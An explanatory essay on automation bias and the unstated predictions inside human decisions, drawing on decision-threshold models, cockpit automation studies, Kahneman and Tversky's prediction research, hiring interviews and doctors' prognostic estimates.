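# Automation bias and the unnoticed predictions people make inside their decisions

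## What is the prediction inside a decision, and what is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output too readily and to neglect information that contradicts it. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits named it in the 1990s, and researchers now look for it wherever people take advice from artificial intelligence (AI), especially in medicine. Much of that advice consists of predictions, such as that a scan probably shows a tumour or that a patient will probably be back in hospital within a month. A doctor who receives such a prediction usually has one of her own, because she needs some idea of what is wrong to choose a treatment. But she may never have put it into words, and she may not think of it as a prediction.

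People who don't notice that they have made a prediction may defer more easily to a machine's, because they are unaware of having an estimate to compare with it. This is a hypothesis, and no study seems to have measured, in the same people, both whether they noticed their own prediction and how they responded to an AI. The relevant evidence is scattered across fields that use the same words for different things, so the terms need defining first.

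### Prediction, valuation and action

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) defines prediction as using information you have to produce information you don't have. This is broader than the everyday meaning, which covers only the future. Working out tomorrow's weather from past weather is a prediction in this sense, and so is working out the right label for a photograph from photographs that people have already labelled, even though the label describes nothing in the future. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) refers to "a forecast (or nowcast)" and also counts classification, the sorting of a case into a category, as prediction.

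A diagnosis fits this definition. A patient either has a tumour in his bowel or does not, but the doctor does not yet know which. She has to infer the answer from his age, his symptoms and perhaps a blood count. A forecast of relapse has the same form, and in both cases events can later prove her right or wrong. She can often get the answer to a question about the present with a biopsy or a colonoscopy, whereas she has to wait to find out about the future. That difference affects what she should do next, but her diagnosis is still an estimate.

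Choosing an action takes both a prediction and a view of how good each possible result would be. In the model that Agrawal and colleagues start from, a person picks an action x, and the result depends on both x and a state of the world θ that she does not know. The value of that result is u(x, θ). A prediction gives her a signal s, which changes the probabilities she attaches to the possible states from F(θ) to F(θ|s). She then picks the x with the highest expected value, ∫u(x, θ) dF(θ|s). To calculate this for each action, she multiplies the value of every possible result by its probability and adds up the products.

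Textbook decision theory assumes that we already know u, which is how good or bad each combination of action and state would be. Agrawal and colleagues drop that assumption because working out these values takes time and effort. They call this work "judgment". Valuation is a safer name, because doctors use "clinical judgment" for the whole process of deciding, including the predictions.

Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The bank would approve a payment it knew was honest and refuse one it knew was fraudulent. When it is unsure, it also has to judge how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer and how bad it would be to approve a fraudulent payment. They also quote an AI report that gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant, and a 0.1 percent chance of not being real. These probabilities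 are not enough to decide whether to do a biopsy. Someone also has to judge how good or bad it would be to do one, or not to, in each of the three cases.

Prediction and valuation are harder to separate in practice than in the model. How much a patient would suffer from an unnecessary biopsy is partly a question of values and partly a prediction. Agrawal and colleagues assume that finding the payoffs requires human understanding and is not a prediction problem, but they end their 2018 paper by asking what will happen when AI learns to predict people's judgment. The distinction still works well enough for a single clinical decision, provided everyone agrees on which unknown they are estimating.

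### The decision threshold

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how a prediction and a valuation combine when there are only two actions, to treat or not to treat, and the patient either has the disease or does not. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, and give each of the four possible results a utility, a number for how good it is:

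- U₁: the doctor acts and the disease is there
- U₂: the doctor acts and there is no disease
- U₃: the doctor does not act and the disease is there
- U₄: the doctor does not act and there is no disease

Acting is the better choice when its expected utility is higher:

p·U₁ + (1 − p)·U₂ > p·U₃ + (1 − p)·U₄

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p·(U₁ − U₃) > (1 − p)·(U₄ − U₂). The difference U₁ − U₃ is the benefit of acting when the disease is there; call it B. The difference U₄ − U₂ is the harm of acting needlessly; call it H. Acting therefore pays when p·B > (1 − p)·H, and the two sides are equal at

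p* = H / (H + B)

This p* is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so if the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before they give chemotherapy. The formula also applies to decisions other than treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* argues for the wider term "decision threshold" because doctors face the same trade-off when they decide whether to refer a patient to a higher level of care.

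For example, a family doctor in England sees a man of 62 whose bowel habit changed two months ago. Under *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026), a guideline from NICE, the body that advises the English health service, she should offer him a stool test for hidden blood. The usual cut-off is 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool, according to *COLOFIT*, a study of how to improve the diagnosis of bowel cancer. His result is 7, but his symptoms have not gone away. She has to decide whether to refer him for urgent investigation anyway.

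The harm of referring a man without cancer covers his worry, the unpleasantness and small risks of the examination, and the place he takes in a queue that is already too long. If we set this harm at H = 1 and the benefit of referring a man who has cancer at B = 32, then p* = 1/33, or about 3%. At a risk of 2%, 20 of 1,000 such men have cancer. Referring all 1,000 would produce 20 × 32 = 640 units of benefit and, from the 980 without cancer, 980 units of harm, so on these values she should not refer. At a risk of 5%, the benefit would be 1,600 units and the harm 950, so she should refer.

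The 32 is there to match official policy. NICE bases its urgent cancer referrals on a threshold of 3%, meaning that at least 3 in 100 people with the symptoms should turn out to have cancer. Few recommendations in its previous guideline went below 5%. The committee wanted to catch more cancers, weighed the financial cost and clinical downsides of referring more people, and agreed on 3%. It doesn't mention a ratio of 32 to 1 in its explanation, but anyone who accepts both the 3% and the formula has accepted the ratio, since 97/3 is about 32.

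If the doctor shares these values and does not refer him, her choice makes sense only if she puts his risk below 3%. If she thinks his risk is 5%, not referring him makes sense only if she values the benefit at less than 19 times the harm. This holds even if she never thought of a number, because she had to either refer him or not, and each choice is right only for some combinations of risk and values. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a bedside tool by using the formula to work out, from a patient's risk, how the two harms must compare for treatment to be worthwhile. For example, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worth giving only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. A doctor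 can ask herself whether she believes that without putting a figure on either harm.

Saying that the doctor's decision implies an estimate means only that the estimate would have justified it. She may have made no estimate at all, and instead copied a colleague or rushed because she was running forty minutes late. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have not widely adopted the threshold model, because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones they seem to use in practice.

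Some evidence suggests that doctors at least move in the direction the formula predicts. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, written cases of suspected lung clots and of leukaemia that might return. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell. But the researchers supplied the benefits and harms and, in the first case of each kind, told participants the probability above which they ought to treat. So the experiment shows that doctors can respond to a threshold they are given, but it doesn't show that they can find one unaided.

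The formula is also limited by its assumption that the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. This assumption fails when the disease is the outcome that treatment should prevent. For example, a doctor might count a second blood clot twice, once as the disease and again as the harm. The formula doesn't allow for a third option either, such as repeating the stool test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer allowed for testing by deriving two thresholds. A doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, test when it is between the two, and treat without testing when it is above the higher one.

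### Predictions that nobody states

An unstated prediction is one that a decision depends on but nobody has put into words or numbers. The doctor's estimate of the man's risk could be unstated in quite different ways.

She may have noticed her prediction. She thinks that cancer is unlikely, writes "reassured, review in four weeks", and would say "one or two percent" if a colleague asked. Specialists often don't state a number. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues remark that experts on leukaemia typically describe the risk of relapse as "high" or "low" and rarely quantify it, though they offer this as background to the design of their cases and did not measure it. It is easy to find out a prediction of this kind by asking for it.

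The prediction may instead be unnoticed, in that she does not recognise it as a prediction. She sees a result of 7, thinks "negative, so no referral", and moves on. If asked, she would say that she had predicted nothing and had only followed the test. But a result under the cut-off lowers the chance of cancer without ruling it out, and she has assumed that the remaining chance is small enough to justify not referring this man, whose symptoms have persisted. How often clinicians do this is hard to study, because asking a clinician about a prediction may make her notice it.

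The estimate may also have blended with the valuation, so that she cannot report either alone. Nixon and colleagues suggest that this happens when researchers ask doctors for probabilities. Morgan and colleagues had earlier surveyed 553 practitioners and found that they widely overestimated the probability of disease. Nixon and colleagues argue that a doctor who fears missing a disease may give a higher number because of that fear, and so report something closer to her readiness to act. In their model, the odds she reports are the true odds multiplied by how many times worse it is to miss the disease than to treat needlessly. A doctor who believed the man's risk was 2% and held the 32-to-1 valuation would then answer "about 40%".

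They worked out what ratio would explain the survey answers, and got 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for coronary artery disease. These are believable attitudes to risk, and an older study of doctors' attitudes found a similar ratio for pneumonia, 14.7. But this is weak support, because the calculation assumes that the doctors' private estimates were exactly right and attributes all of the error to valuation. It would have produced some ratio whatever the true cause. Nobody has tested the idea directly. If the idea is correct, asking a doctor for her prediction is not enough to find out what it is.

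### Automation bias

Some AI systems produce only a risk score, which is a probability or level of risk. A doctor can compare it with her own prediction if she knows she has one. Other systems recommend an action, so their output combines a prediction with somebody's valuation. Research on automation bias began with systems that recommend actions.

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulator with an engine on fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the other engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots followed the advice, although cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The term "automation bias" was in use by 1996, when it appeared in the full title of a NASA paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Decision Making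 In A High-Tech World*.

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this work, the psychologist Linda Skitka separates two kinds of mistake. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong directive from an automated system without checking it, or in spite of contrary information. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. One of her experiments measured both. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to track a target with a joystick, watch gauges and report their position. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave directives. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong directive six times. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

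On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, and only one student followed none. Even so, they responded correctly to more events in total than students without it, about 89 against 84. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced events correctly about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. One experiment on undergraduates using a joystick is weak evidence about radiologists, but later studies have found doctors following wrong AI advice as well.

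In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as errors of these two kinds that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so this definition attributes the errors to saving effort. Other researchers attribute them to excessive trust. Jovchevski and colleagues think the two explanations fit different behaviour. They call it weak automation bias when people never look at the contrary evidence available to them, and strong automation bias when people look at it and still follow the machine. Suppose software scanning the bowel patient's record raises no alarm, although a nurse has noted that he is losing weight. The doctor shows the weak form if she doesn't open the notes, and the strong form if she reads about the weight loss and still defers to the software.

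Either way, her error counts as automation bias only if there was contrary evidence that she could have used. In the cockpit experiments, that evidence was visible on a dial. In a consulting room, some of it may be only the doctor's own sense of how ill the patient is, and it is much less clear what it would mean for her to neglect an estimate she never noticed making.

Some related terms are easy to confuse with automation bias. Complacency is failing to monitor a system because one assumes it is working, and it overlaps heavily with the weak form of automation bias. Anchoring is the influence of a first number or suggestion on a later estimate, whether it came from a machine, a colleague or a roll of the dice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people discount an algorithm's advice, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them.

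Automation bias has since entered legislation. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and as far as they know the first that any EU law has named. They find the Act's definition convenient for lawyers but too simple as science. They also doubt that anyone could easily enforce the rule, because proving that an overseer was biased requires knowing what the right decision was without the bias, which is often difficult or impossible.

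## What shows that people overlook their own predictions?

Psychologists have known for half a century that people often predict badly, but people can predict badly without overlooking the prediction. A manager who hires the wrong person may have known that she was guessing how he would do. Most of the evidence from outside medicine could mean either that people didn't realise they were predicting or that they realised it and predicted badly. The difference matters because pointing out a prediction helps only someone who has missed it.

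### Predictions that match evaluations

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave people descriptions of first-year college students that a counsellor had supposedly written after interviewing them. Each description was a list of five adjectives, such as "intelligent" and "hard-working", in one study, and a paragraph about the student's background and how he was settling in in another. One group evaluated the descriptions by estimating what percentage of the class had descriptions that indicated higher academic ability. Another group predicted each student's year-end average grade and its rank in the class.

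Predicting a student's grades from a counsellor's description involves more uncertainty than evaluating that description against others. For example, the counsellor may have misjudged the student, or the student may fall ill during the year. Predictions should therefore be closer to the average than evaluations, and the weaker the evidence, the closer they should be.

Suppose grades in the class average 2.5, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far they typically lie from the average) of 0.6. Suppose the descriptions correlate 0.3 with grades, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One student's description is better than 90% of the others. If both descriptions and grades follow a bell curve, his description is 1.28 standard deviations above average. The best prediction for his grades is 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.38 standard deviations above average, which is 2.5 + 0.38 × 0.6,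 or about 2.73, near the 65th percentile of the class. Someone who gave his grades the same percentile as his description would predict 3.27.

The lower figure is better because some students with glowing descriptions are as good as they sound, but others had a counsellor who happened to be generous that day. Fewer had a counsellor who happened to be harsh, since a harsh description would have kept them out of this group. On average, then, their grades fall short of their descriptions, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

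Kahneman and Tversky's predictors made almost no allowance for the uncertainty of predicting grades from the descriptions. With the adjectives, the standard deviation of each person's answers averaged 25.7 percentile points among the 38 evaluators and 24.0 among the 36 predictors. With the paragraphs, it averaged 22.2 among 37 evaluators and 21.4 among 63 predictors. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the descriptions had correlated 0.3 with grades, the predictions should have been less than half as spread out as the evaluations. The two groups' average answers for each description were also nearly the same, except that predictions from the adjectives were consistently a little higher.

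These people must have known they were predicting, because the researchers had asked them to. They may have missed that their answer was really an evaluation. Each group saw only one of the two questions, so nobody could notice that both were getting the same answer. But a 1972 master's thesis by Beyth, which Kahneman and Tversky describe, makes even that oversight doubtful. Beyth gave statistics students seven accounts of practice lessons by trainee teachers. Some of the students both evaluated the lessons and predicted how good the teachers would be five years later, and their two sets of answers still did not differ significantly. These students saw both questions, so they had the chance to notice that the prediction was harder.

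Israeli army officers who assessed candidates for officer training were well aware of research showing that their predictions correlated only 0.2 to 0.4 with results. When researchers asked them to predict the final grade of each successful candidate, they made no visible allowance for this. Across more than 200 cases, their predictions were about as spread out as the real grades, although they predicted too few failures. Predictions should be that spread out only if they are nearly perfect.

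People make the same mistake about unknowns in the present. Kahneman and Tversky told 108 psychology graduate students that a randomly chosen person had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that the score was the sum of a true value and a random error. A score that high probably includes some good luck, so the true value is probably a bit lower. But when the students gave upper and lower limits for the true value, 73 centred the range on 140 and only 24 shifted it down.

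One of the experiments fits better with the idea that people overlook something. Three groups predicted the grades of ten imaginary students from identical percentile scores. The first group learned that the scores were the students' rankings on grades, so they only had to convert between scales. The second group learned that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which the same person could do quite differently after a bad night's sleep. The third group learned that they came from a test of sense of humour. Each extra percentile point raised the predicted grade by 0.030 in the first group, 0.029 in the second and 0.022 in the third. So people treated an unreliable test of concentration almost as if it were the grades themselves, but discounted the test of humour, though not enough. They seem able to moderate a prediction when the evidence is obviously about something else,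 but seem to forget to when it resembles the outcome. However, the instructions also told the humour group that nobody could predict grades accurately from humour, and this warning may have made them cautious.

### Answering an easier question

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed a general explanation called attribute substitution. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one about the same thing without noticing. In the grades experiments, the hard question is what grades the student will get, and the easy one is how impressive he sounds. Someone who finds him very impressive picks a correspondingly high grade, and this looks like a prediction because it is expressed as a grade.

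In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known case, the easy question is instead about similarity. They described a graduate student, Tom W., as intelligent but uncreative, orderly, and given to corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. A second group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. A third group estimated the base rates, or the share of all graduate students in each field, and put 20% in humanities and education and only 7% in computer science. Yet more than 95% of the second group thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities and education.

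The psychology students also thought little of the evidence. They knew the description came from projective tests, in which a psychologist interprets a person's responses to vague images or prompts. When the researchers asked how often people would predict the right field from such tests, the students' median estimate was 23%. Since they trusted the evidence so little, they should have kept their predictions closer to the base rates.

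In a follow-up with five other descriptions, the researchers told one group that people like them got 55% of such predictions right and told another group 27%. The second group was less confident, putting the chance that its first choice was correct at 56% on average, against 70% in the first group, but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. These people knew that they were predicting and would often be wrong, but they ignored this when they chose their answers.

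Attribute substitution explains that pattern well. If people judge resemblance when asked for a prediction, doubts about the evidence needn't change their answer, because a description of Tom resembles a computer scientist just as much when the description is unreliable. Under this theory, someone can also know that she was asked for a prediction without noticing that she hasn't made one.

The evidence that people do not notice the swap is indirect. It consists mainly of two groups giving the same answers to two different questions. A participant who knowingly swapped the questions, thinking "I have no idea how to get from this to his grades, so I'll go by how good he sounds," would give the same answer as someone who swapped them without noticing.

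### Why a coherent answer feels accurate

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, separate predictive judgments from evaluative ones. A predictive judgment aims at a true value. They count diagnosis as predictive, along with answering questions such as "How well will this new product sell?" Evaluative judgments include setting a prison sentence, grading an essay and answering "How well did my assistant perform this year?" They also include weighing the pros and cons of several options, which is close to valuation. Kahneman and Tversky used "evaluation" more narrowly, to mean a rating of the evidence.

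Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write that the boundary between predictive and evaluative judgments is fuzzy and that people who make judgments are "often unaware of it". Professionals feel much the same when they make either kind, and defend both in similar ways. This claim comes close to saying that people overlook their own predictions, but it rests on examples such as judges and professors, not on an experiment. The same unawareness could also lead to the opposite mistake, as when a judge searching for the "right" sentence treats a question of values as if it had a factual answer.

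They explain more fully why judgments feel right. They ask readers to estimate the chance that Michael Gambardi, a fictional executive, will still be in a new job as chief executive after two years. Two start-ups he founded failed, but he rescued a struggling company, and colleagues find him honest but abrasive. When they gave the case to 115 business students, the estimates ranged from 10% to 95%. They suggest that each student stopped at a number that seemed to fit the evidence comfortably, and they call this sense of fit an internal signal that the judgment is complete. The signal feels the same when a candidate is real, but here it can't be a sign of accuracy, because Gambardi doesn't exist and there is no outcome to predict.

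People can even feel more confident in predictions that are less accurate. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict grades from pairs of aptitude tests, and told them that all the tests were equally good predictors. The tests in one pair were highly correlated, and those in the other were unrelated. People were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, presumably because its scores tended to agree. But correlated tests partly repeat the same information, so together they predict grades less well. If each test correlates 0.4 with grades, two unrelated tests used together correlate about 0.57 with grades, while two tests that correlate 0.8 with each other reach only about 0.42.

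A later chapter of *Noise* traces this misplaced confidence to a common failure to separate two steps, "evaluating cases on the evidence available and predicting actual outcomes". If that is right, an interviewer could form a clear picture of a candidate, feel that her work is done, and not notice that she has moved from describing him to predicting what he will do. But this feeling doesn't depend on ignorance of how unreliable interviews are. Kahneman and Tversky remark that many people who knew this have still felt very sure about a candidate they were interviewing.

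### Hiring decisions

Employers usually ask an interviewer whom to hire rather than ask her for a forecast, so her prediction can stay unstated, as a doctor's often does. Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, argues that people resist using tests and formulas partly because they don't see hiring as a matter of probability. He thinks they assume that the right person, correctly assessed, is certain to succeed, so any failure must come from a mistake in the assessment. One of his examples is a trade magazine article that attributed 20% of success in many top jobs to technical competence and the rest to psychological factors, which leaves no share for events nobody could have known about when hiring. In his own illustrative chart, the unpredictable share is 70%.

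A manager who thinks this way may well not notice that she is making a prediction. She would think she was finding out what a candidate is like, and that his future performance would simply follow. But Highhouse says he inferred this belief from earlier research, and he did not test it. Some of the surveys he cites suggest that people in hiring know quite well what they are doing. In one survey of 206 human resources professionals, more than three times as many considered tests an effective way to judge candidates as did not. By a similar margin, they agreed that they could learn more from an informal chat. Highhouse also describes a second belief, that experience makes people good at predicting behaviour by intuition. This explains the survey answers just as well, and someone who believes it knows that she is predicting.

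Managers may also keep such beliefs because little contradicts them. *Why don't they learn*, a reply to Highhouse, points out that feedback on hiring is late and incomplete. A manager often hears nothing more about the people she rejected, and probably assumes she was right to reject them. She could be fully aware of her predictions and still not find out how poor they were.

Unstructured interviews, in which interviewers can ask each candidate whatever they like, give people plenty of material for a coherent story. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested whether people can make such a story from meaningless material. In the study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grades for a particular term. Before predicting, the interviewers also learned the student's previous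 average grade, and that this was the best single predictor of future grades at the university.

In one version, the interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and after a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer by a rule that ignored what the question meant. The interviewee said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. No interview broke down. When these interviewers rated their agreement that they could infer a lot about the person, they averaged 2.83 on a four-point scale. Interviewers who had received honest answers to the same type of question averaged 2.72, which was not significantly different.

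Interviewing also made the predictions worse. Predictions after an interview correlated 0.31 with the actual grades. When 68 of the same participants predicted the grades of a student they had not interviewed, the correlation was 0.61, and the previous grade average alone would have correlated 0.65. Dana and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that useless information draws attention away from useful information. In a second study, participants watched recorded interviews, and this did not make their predictions worse. The correlation was 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without one. But people were still poor at recognising random answers. Of the 32 who had watched an interview with random answers, 19 judged it genuine, although the researchers had just told them that half of the recordings were random.

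Like the people in the 1973 experiments, these participants knew that they were predicting, because that was the stated purpose of the interview. But they failed to see how little the interview had told them. In a third study, the researchers explained the whole procedure to 169 other students and asked which kinds of interview would lead to the most accurate predictions. Even then, 57% ranked an interview with random answers above no interview. Those students also knew that the interview was for making predictions, but they were wrong about what would help.

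### Forecasting one's own choices

In *Noisy Foresight*, Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) studied a prediction that they did not ask participants to make. Participants decided how much of a dollar to invest, and the right amount depended on what they themselves would do a moment later.

Suppose a participant has a dollar and can withdraw any part of it now at full value. Whatever she leaves invested has an even chance of returning $3.00 or 20 cents per dollar. Once she sees the result, she can accept it or take 80 cents per dollar instead. If she invests half of her dollar and the investment does well, she ends up with $2.00. If it does badly, she takes the 80-cent rate and ends up with 90 cents. She would never accept the 20 cents, so raising it to 60 cents should not change how much she invests.

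Yet about 60% of participants changed their investment when the researchers changed a return of this kind. They also invested less than they did in an equivalent lottery, which in this example would offer $3.00 or 80 cents. Participants understood the later choice itself. The researchers excluded the roughly 10% who often took the smaller amount at that point, and the rest rarely made that mistake. Participants showed almost no sign of learning over twenty versions of the problem. They repeatedly turned down the bad return and then invested in the next round as if they might have to accept it.

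In University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026), Kendall explains that people think "in a forward, time-progressing kind of way" and don't consider how tomorrow's choice should affect today's. That would be an overlooked prediction, because they had all the information they needed to work out what they would do but apparently never asked themselves. The Journal of the European Economic Association has published the research.

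Chakraborty and Kendall's statistical analysis complicates this reading. They compared several models of how participants might have been thinking. In one, people ignore the 80-cent option completely, as we might expect of someone who never thought about her later choice. A "noisy self" model fitted better. In it, people expect to choose correctly most of the time but think they may slip, especially when the two amounts are close. By that account, participants did predict their own behaviour and were too pessimistic about it. But the models were fitted to how much people invested, which is not a record of what they expected. Someone who glanced over all the numbers and invested less whenever one looked bad might produce much the same data without predicting anything.

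Of these experiments, this one best supports the idea that people overlook predictions, because the prediction was unstated and would have been easy to get right. It was still quite different from a doctor's or a manager's prediction. The participants had to predict a choice they controlled themselves, whereas a manager has to predict what somebody else will do.

### Asking people directly

The obvious test would be to ask people whether a task involves a prediction. None of these experiments included that question, and no published study seems to have 'done so, although researchers in another field may have run such a test under a different name. The hiring surveys come fairly close, but their questions were about which methods work, not whether choosing a candidate means forecasting anything.

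Such a study would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give managers a list of ordinary tasks, such as shortlisting applicants or setting a customer's credit limit, and ask which of them require an estimate of something unknown. They could then have some managers write down that estimate before deciding. If the managers who had said that no estimate was needed changed their decisions most, that would suggest they had overlooked it. The other managers would need an equally demanding task, such as writing down their reasons, because thinking for longer may also change people's decisions.

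## Do clinicians recognise the forecasts in their decisions?

Researchers don't seem to have asked doctors that question either. They have studied how much doctors write and say about the future, how accurate doctors' probability estimates are when asked for, and how well those estimates match the doctors' actions. This evidence is indirect, because a doctor who never mentions a forecast may not have noticed it or may have kept it to herself.

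### How prognosis disappeared from a textbook

A prognosis is a prediction of how an illness will turn out. *The Role of Prognosis in Clinical Decision Making* (Christakis and Sachs, 1996) calls prognosis fundamental to much of clinical practice, but textbooks tend to ignore it. In *The Ellipsis of Prognosis in Modern Medical Thought*, Christakis (1997) tried to find out when this neglect began by reading the entry on lobar pneumonia in all 22 editions of *The Principles and Practice of Medicine*, a standard textbook that William Osler first published in 1892. Prognosis took up 11% of the 1892 entry, about as much as diagnosis or treatment. Its share fell to 6.6% in 1924 and 4.1% in 1947, and the 1988 entry did not discuss it.

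In 1892 pneumonia killed one in four or five people who caught it, and Osler admitted that no medicine could cut it short. Predicting who would survive was one of the few useful things a doctor could do. Even in 1924, a textbook advised doctors to put a needle into the chest or take an X-ray to tell a burst abscess from a thickened lung lining, though they could treat neither.

Then antibiotics arrived, and a doctor who prescribed penicillin for pneumonia could usually take recovery for granted. Christakis argues that doctors came to see prognosis as part of diagnosis and treatment, and so stopped giving it separate attention. He thinks a broader change also contributed. Doctors had begun to think less about the course of each patient's illness and more about the disease, which they expected to progress in much the same way in everyone.

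This could explain why a prediction goes unnoticed. A doctor who prescribes penicillin still expects her patient to recover, but she is right so often that it may not feel like a prediction. However, Christakis studied a textbook, not doctors' thoughts, and he points out that the textbook also changed in other ways. By 1988 its main readers were students and hospital trainees, and specialist books covered much of what only it had once covered. Antibiotics also can't explain the first part of the decline, since prognosis had already lost two-fifths of its share by 1924, when treatment had barely changed. Meanwhile diagnosis, which is also a prediction, grew until it filled most of the entry.

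Doctors also have reasons to keep quiet about forecasts they have noticed. Christakis reports in *Prognostication and Bioethics* that doctors find prognosis stressful, particularly near the end of life, and cope partly by avoiding it. They must be aware of the task to find it stressful. Any forecasts they do overlook are probably routine ones, such as that a chest infection will clear up.

### The surprise question

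One way to reveal a doctor's unstated forecast is to ask, "Would you be surprised if this person died within the next year?" Doctors use this "surprise question" to find people who may need palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than to cure. The question is about whether death is possible rather than likely, because clinicians tend to be too optimistic when they predict survival directly.

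*The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 groups of patients, totalling 68,829 people. The clinicians, mostly doctors, had answered "not surprised" for 69% of the patients who died and "surprised" for 69% of those who survived. Of the patients whose death would not have surprised them, 40% died, compared with 11% of the others. The figures varied a lot between studies, but clinicians clearly know something about who will die.

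Two doctors' forecasts may be better than one. In *Observational study of agreement between attending and trainee physicians*, 57% of patients died within a year when neither the senior doctor nor the trainee would have been surprised by their deaths, compared with 8.3% when both would have been surprised.

It is less clear that these doctors had a forecast before anyone asked for it. Suppose a doctor has a definite probability of death in mind for each patient, and a fixed level above which death would no longer surprise her. If we order her patients from lowest to highest probability, her answers should switch from "surprised" to "not surprised" only once. *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care* (White, Oostendorp and colleagues, 2021) checked this with 250 family doctors (GPs) in six European countries. For each of up to 20 invented cases,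 the GPs answered the surprise question and estimated the chance of death within a year.

Only 45% of the GPs switched just once from surprised to unsurprised as their estimates of the chance of death rose. The rest went back and forth, so a GP might be surprised by a death she had rated 45% likely but not by one she had rated 40% likely. The estimate above which GPs were consistently unsurprised averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 22.7 percentage points, so the same answer from two GPs could reflect very different forecasts. An average near 50% also suggests that many GPs took the question to be about whether death was likely, which is not its purpose.

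Practice might make doctors more consistent. About half of the GPs who had used the question in their work switched only once, compared with about a third of those who had not. But some of these doctors may have had only a vague sense that a patient was doing badly and turned it into a forecast when the researchers asked.

### Asking doctors for probabilities

Medical schools teach students a Bayesian calculation, in which they estimate how likely a disease is before a test and then adjust that probability according to the result and the test's reliability. Reid, Lane and Feinstein (1998) telephoned 300 practising doctors for *Academic Calculations versus Clinical Judgments*, and only 8 said they used this calculation.

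The others may still have allowed for errors in test results. Of the 300, 174 said they used a test's sensitivity and specificity, meaning how often it is right in people with the disease and in people without it. Instead of using the formal method, nearly all of these doctors relied on how often results had proved right in patients whose true condition later became clear. A doctor who keeps track in this way knows that a test result can be wrong, even if she never calculates a probability.

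*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports the survey that Nixon and colleagues later reanalysed. It covered 553 practitioners in American primary care, most of them doctors and just over half still in training. They read four ordinary cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives their median estimates and, in brackets, the range that the researchers took from published evidence.

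| Condition | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

Every estimate is too high, but we can learn little from some of the errors. A probability can't be below zero, so a careless guess about a rare disease will nearly always be too high. The urinary case involved a man with smelly urine and no pain. Current guidelines don't count bacteria without symptoms as an infection, but the definition has changed, and someone using an older one might well answer 80%.

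Neither excuse applies to pneumonia. Practitioners estimated that it was about twice as likely as it really was, and 72.5% would have prescribed antibiotics even after a negative X-ray. Nixon and colleagues' explanation, that fear of missing a disease raises the estimate, could apply here.

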